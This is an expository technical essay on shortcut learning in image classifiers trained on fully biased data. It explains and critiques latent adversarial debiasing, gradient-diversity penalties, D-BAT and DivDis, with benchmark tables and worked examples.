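Suppose every handwritten 3 in a dataset is red, every 7 is blue, and each other digit has its own colour. One developer wants a classifier that identifies the digit, and another wants one that identifies the colour. The second developer labels each colour with its matching digit, so red is "3" and blue is "7". Their training sets are therefore identical, and the same training method gives them the same classifier. For a red 7, the first developer wants the answer "7" and the second wants "3", so the classifier can be right for at most one of them. On pictures whose digit and colour don't match, its accuracies for the two tasks therefore add up to at most 100%. A method that scores 99% on these pictures for the first developer scores at most 1% for the second, regardless of the size of the network or the number of matching pictures in training.

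When every training example is biased, held-out data from the same distribution cannot distinguish classifiers that use the confounding signal from those that use the intended one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines the ε-optimal set as all classifiers whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε. When ε is small, these classifiers give almost the same answers on any data from that distribution, including a validation set. At a bias ratio of 100%, the set includes classifiers based on the confounding signal even when ε is zero.

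A few correctly labelled counterexamples would distinguish the two rules, because only the shape rule gets them right, though a network may still ignore them. Darlow and colleagues argue that the causal signal must carry more information about the label than the confounding signal does. When every example is biased, both signals determine the label completely, so neither carries more information than the other.

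Collecting pictures from several sources helps only if the misleading correlation varies between them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for a linear model with Gaussian noise. They study methods that look for features with the same relationship to the label in every source. If both colour and shape meet this condition, no amount of data can separate them. In their simulations, making the sources more different raised the share of correctly identified features from 20% to 100%.

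*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with real photographs, which Nam and colleagues had used to test Learning from Failure. The photographs show six actions in typical places, so the same pictures and labels would work equally well for training a classifier of places.

### Latent adversarial debiasing

To identify the misleading signal, Darlow and colleagues assume that it is the one a simple classifier learns first. Their method, latent adversarial debiasing (LAD), trains such a classifier, uses it to alter the training pictures until the signal no longer indicates the label, and then trains a second classifier on the altered pictures.

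The method first needs a way to change a picture without turning it into noise. It uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a pair of networks that compress and rebuild pictures. The encoder converts a picture x into a set of vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. The decoder turns the codes back into a picture:

h = enc(x), x̂ = dec(h).

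The list had 20 codes for the digits and 2,056 for CIFAR-10, each 64 numbers long. Because the decoder receives only codes from the list, its pictures should stay close to those in the training data. Early trials with ordinary autoencoders convinced the researchers that they needed a strong constraint like this.

Next, a small network f with one hidden layer of 100 units learns to predict the label from the codes, ŷ = f(h). The codes describe both the colour and the shape of a digit, but f will probably rely mainly on colour because colour is easier to learn.

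The method then changes the codes to make f as uncertain as possible. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of f's probabilities,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. If f gives one digit 99% and divides the rest equally among the other nine, H is 0.08. If it gives each digit 10%, H reaches its maximum of 2.3. The objective is

maximise over δ: H(f(quantise(h + δ, G))),

where G is the list of codes and "quantise" moves each vector to the nearest code on it. Each step of the walk is

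δ = α × [g − mean(g)] / std(g), with g = ∂H/∂h.

Here g is the gradient of the entropy, with its mean and standard deviation taken over all its entries for one picture, and α sets the step size. When f is very confident, small changes to the codes barely affect its entropy, so the raw gradient is tiny. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps every step about the same length, even as f becomes uncertain, so the number of steps largely determines how much a picture changes. Darlow and colleagues used 20 steps with α = 0.1 for digits on coloured backgrounds, 7 steps with α = 0.1 for coloured digits, and 4 steps with α = 0.07 for corrupted CIFAR-10.

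The walk resembles an adversarial attack, which slightly changes a picture's pixels to raise a classifier's loss. Raising the loss here might just give each 3 another digit's colour, whereas raising the entropy favours a colour that isn't associated with any one digit.

Finally, the decoder turns the new codes h_δ into a picture, x_δ = dec(h_δ), which keeps the label of the original picture. A ResNet-20, a standard image network with 20 layers, trains on these pictures. If the walk has removed the colour signal and kept the shape, the network has to learn the shape.

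### Accuracy without counterexamples

The table shows accuracy after training at a bias ratio of 100%. In the "independent" test, the confounding signal is unrelated to the label. In the "constant" test, it is the same for every picture, as in the original white-on-black digits.

| Dataset | Ordinary network, independent | LAD, independent | Ordinary network, constant | LAD, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
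| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.0% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 95.4% |
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 98.9% | 9.9% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 12.2% | 39.9% | 21.5% | 51.9% |

The digit results are close to what a network can achieve on ordinary MNIST. On corrupted CIFAR-10, LAD more than triples the ordinary network's score, but Nam and colleagues reached 80.0% on this task by training on unbiased pictures. Some of the corruptions, such as pixelation and JPEG compression, destroy detail that no later step can restore, and the VQ-VAE's pictures are blurry.

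Darlow and colleagues report gains of 76.1, 35.5 and 8.3 percentage points over earlier methods. The first gain is over ReBias trained at a bias ratio of 99.9%, and the other two are over Learning from Failure at 99.5%. When the earlier methods train at 99%, LAD's lead falls to about 11 points on coloured backgrounds and 25 on coloured digits. On corrupted CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure is then ahead by 1.4 points, having trained with 500 counterexamples among 50,000 pictures. Darlow and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are not directly comparable, since the earlier ones need some counterexamples. LAD's performance on the digits without any is a real achievement, but the size of the reported gains depends heavily on which bias ratio is chosen for the earlier methods.

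The ordinary network's score of 0% in the independent test is odd, because a network that uses only colour should score about 10%. If the ten colours are assigned at random, about one test picture in ten has the colour that matched its digit in training, and the network would get those pictures right. The most likely explanation is that the digit tests left out the matching pictures. This would hardly affect LAD's scores on the digits.

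Whether the test included pictures that match the bias could matter for CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network's 12.2% accuracy is compatible with either kind of test. Nam and colleagues report 39.6% accuracy for Learning from Failure on counterexamples alone, at a bias ratio of 99%. If the CIFAR-10 test also left out matching pictures, the two methods performed almost equally well.

The choice of settings is a more serious uncertainty. Darlow and colleagues say that they chose the number and size of the steps by a brief search and cross-validation, but they don't say whether the validation pictures were biased. With fully biased pictures, a network trained on unaltered images would already score close to 100% by reading the colour, so the scores would give no reason to prefer 20 steps to none. With unbiased pictures, the search could find the right number, but the developer would have used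 the counterexamples that the method is supposed to do without. The developer could also choose the settings by checking that the colours had changed in the altered pictures and the digits had not, but that requires knowing that the digits matter.

### If colour were the right answer

LAD works on coloured digits because the unwanted signal, colour, is the easy one to learn. When Nam and colleagues reversed the task and trained an ordinary network on biased data to name the colour, it was almost always right.

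At a bias ratio of 100%, the digit and colour tasks have the same training set, so LAD would produce the same final classifier for both. That classifier identifies the digit correctly 98.9% of the time. When colours are random, the digit matches the colour in only one picture in ten, so LAD would reduce an almost perfect colour classifier to about 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Nobody seems to have run this test, but the result follows from the method.

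Easy signals are often the ones people want a model to use. A machine that sorts tomatoes by ripeness should use their colour. If all the ripe tomatoes in its training set were round and all the unripe ones were plum-shaped, LAD would probably remove the colour and leave the shape. Teney and colleagues mention a claim from language research that any simple correlation in a dataset is likely to be misleading. They think this rule may be useful for complex tasks but cannot hold for all of them.

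Even when the easy signal is the wrong one, f may also learn some of the causal signal, which the walk will then damage. The altered pictures kept the digits' shapes almost intact when the backgrounds were coloured, but some shapes, especially those of the nines, began to change when the digits were coloured. A larger f or a longer walk would presumably do more damage.

Correction can fail even when the misleading signal is known. *What is Missing?* (2026) trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. The researchers penalised the network for relying on the patch. It then did well on pictures without patches, but still failed on malignant lesions when the researchers added patches. The network had learned that a missing patch meant cancer, and the penalty applied only to patches that were present.

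*BiasEdit* (2026) also creates counterexamples, but it first uses statistics to find attributes that appear in most pictures of a class. It assumes that a few pictures of each class lack the attribute. If every dog picture in a sample showed both ears and grass, their frequency would not show which to edit.

### Training classifiers to disagree

A developer can train several classifiers that use different signals and choose between them later, instead of assuming that the harder signal is right. Retraining the same network from different random starting points does not produce this variety, because every copy tends to learn the easy signal.

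Teney and colleagues add a penalty that needs nothing beyond the biased training set. For each training picture, they calculate how each classifier's top score would change with small changes to its input features h. This gives a gradient for each classifier, and the penalty for a pair is

∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h),

the dot product of the two gradients. It is large if both classifiers respond strongly to the same features, and zero if one responds only to colour and the other only to shape.

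Their test pictures were collages of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a vehicle or animal from CIFAR-10. In training, every block indicated the label. The researchers then tested the classifiers on pictures in which only one block indicated it. The table shows the accuracy of the best classifier in each collection. The last row comes from separate training runs in which only the named block indicated the label.

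| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary classifiers | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained on that block alone | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary classifiers relied on the digit. With the penalty, every block had at least one classifier in each collection that used it, though harder signals took more classifiers to find. The figures are for the best classifier on each test, so they apply only if the developer can identify it.

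The gain was smaller on the photographs of actions. The best of 64 classifiers scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. An ordinary classifier built on a fixed pretrained network averaged 62.0%, close to the 63.0% that Nam and colleagues reported for Learning from Failure. Much of that method's apparent advantage on this dataset may therefore come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

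Two methods from 2022 also use unlabelled pictures that include the missing combinations. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one classifier normally. They then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled pictures. Their method, D-BAT, adds this loss for each unlabelled picture:

A = −ln[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classifiers' probabilities for classes 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two would differ if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both are 99% sure of "dog", A is 3.9. If one is 99% sure of "dog" and the other 99% sure of "cat", A is 0.02.

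Suppose the first classifier uses the setting and labels a cat on grass as a dog. The second can disagree on all such pictures by using the animal, so it would label this one as a cat. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case with two binary signals, the second classifier learns the other signal if the extra data contain the missing combinations.

The next table shows the accuracy of the better of D-BAT's two classifiers when the training data had no counterexamples. The unlabelled pictures came either from the test distribution or from classes outside the task.

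| Training pictures | Ordinary network | D-BAT, test distribution | D-BAT, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The coloured-digit result with other classes comes from an easier five-digit version, on which the ordinary network scored 27.1%. The full version's 12.3% is close to what a network that reads only colour should score, unlike the 0% in the LAD paper. On cars and trucks, D-BAT lost most of its advantage when the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead.

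Lee and colleagues train both classifiers at once as two "heads", small output layers on a shared network. Their method, DivDis, minimises

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ R(fᵢ).

L is the ordinary loss on the training data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures. R discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same label. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the three terms.

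Penalising the mutual information, I, between two heads' answers rewards independence rather than constant disagreement. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled pictures, with 25 of each combination of animal and setting. A head that uses the animal and one that uses the setting agree on 50 and disagree on 50. Neither head's answer helps predict the other's, so I is zero. A head that reversed every answer of the setting head would disagree with it on all 100, but it would still be using the setting, and I would be at its maximum.

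On a version of Waterbirds without counterexamples, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, using 16 labelled pictures to choose between its two heads. Choosing between two independently trained networks in the same way gave 36.0%, because neither had learned to rely on the birds. The DivDis researchers' implementation of Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty scored 33.4%, but they limited every method to two classifiers, whereas Teney and colleagues used between 8 and 96. On digits joined to cars or trucks, DivDis scored above 75%, while ordinary training, group DRO and Just Train Twice did no better than chance.

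### What the unlabelled pictures contain

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested D-BAT and DivDis with different mixtures of unlabelled pictures. D-BAT worked best when every unlabelled picture was a counterexample, and DivDis worked best when half of them were. Each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mixture was not its best one.

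The two losses explain the difference. D-BAT trains its second classifier to disagree with the first on every unlabelled picture, including a dog on grass, where the animal and the setting indicate the same label. The second classifier can disagree on that picture only by going against what it learned from the labelled dogs. DivDis trains its classifiers to make independent predictions, and the two correct rules are independent only when they agree on half of the pictures. Its tests on Waterbirds and on digits with vehicles used unlabelled pictures from test-like data. In the vehicle set, the two signals were uncorrelated, which suits DivDis.

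Both methods fall to chance-level performance as the unlabelled pictures also become fully biased. A developer would gain nothing by collecting more photographs, labelled or not, from the same dog walkers and cat owners. The unlabelled pictures must come from a source with a different selection process, such as a security camera or the deployed system.

*Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023) tries to avoid collecting additional real data. It trains a diffusion model on the available pictures to generate new ones, some with new combinations of features, and trains a set of classifiers to disagree on the generated pictures. On a benchmark in which every feature matched the label perfectly, these classifiers were about as diverse as those from methods that use additional real data. The approach depends on the diffusion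 model producing combinations of features that are absent from its training data.

Disagreement also does not guarantee that any of the classifiers is right. Suppose two unlabelled pictures both show dogs, and three classifiers label them "cat, cat", "dog, cat" and "cat, dog". Any two classifiers agree on at most one picture, so they are as diverse as the method could require, yet none is right more than half the time. Benoit and colleagues prove that the same can happen with n pictures and 2n − 1 classifiers. The methods work in practice because networks learn some rules more readily than others, and the second rule a network learns is often the one people want.

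This makes the result depend on the pretrained network. On Waterbirds without counterexamples and on a set of household objects, switching from the best network to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The best network for one dataset was not the best for the other, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would do well. Training more classifiers didn't help. With one network, D-BAT's best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 57.1% with either two or five classifiers.

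In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled pictures fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones. With one unlabelled set, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and a convolutional network 56.7%. With the other set, they scored 55.4% and 77.0%.

### Choosing between the classifiers

A few labelled counterexamples are enough to choose between two classifiers. Suppose one uses the animal and labels 90% of counterexamples correctly. If the other always gives the opposite answer on these pictures, it labels 10% correctly. A single labelled counterexample then identifies the better classifier 90% of the time, and a majority vote over three does so 97% of the time.

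Lee and colleagues rank the unlabelled pictures by how strongly the heads disagree and ask a person to label the top few. In their tests without counterexamples, DivDis with four labels did better than either adding 128 labelled pictures to ordinary training or retraining the last layer on them. A person can also choose a head without labelling anything, by looking at maps of the regions each head responds to. For one picture of a digit joined to a vehicle, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's the vehicle. But a few labels are safer, because such maps performed poorly on watermarks.

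A single network's uncertainty is a poor guide to which pictures to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows with a two-feature example that a model that has learned a misleading correlation can be confidently wrong where training data are sparse. A network that relies on grass to identify dogs would classify a cat on a lawn as a dog with high confidence, so choosing pictures by the network's uncertainty would never select that one for labelling.

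Training several networks can reveal the problem when training one does not. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) trained ensembles of three networks on coloured digits in which colour predicted the label perfectly. On almost all the test images, the networks in an ensemble ended up fully confident in their predictions but in full disagreement with each other. A developer who saw this would know that the training data did not settle whether the label depended on colour or shape, and could label some of those images to find out.
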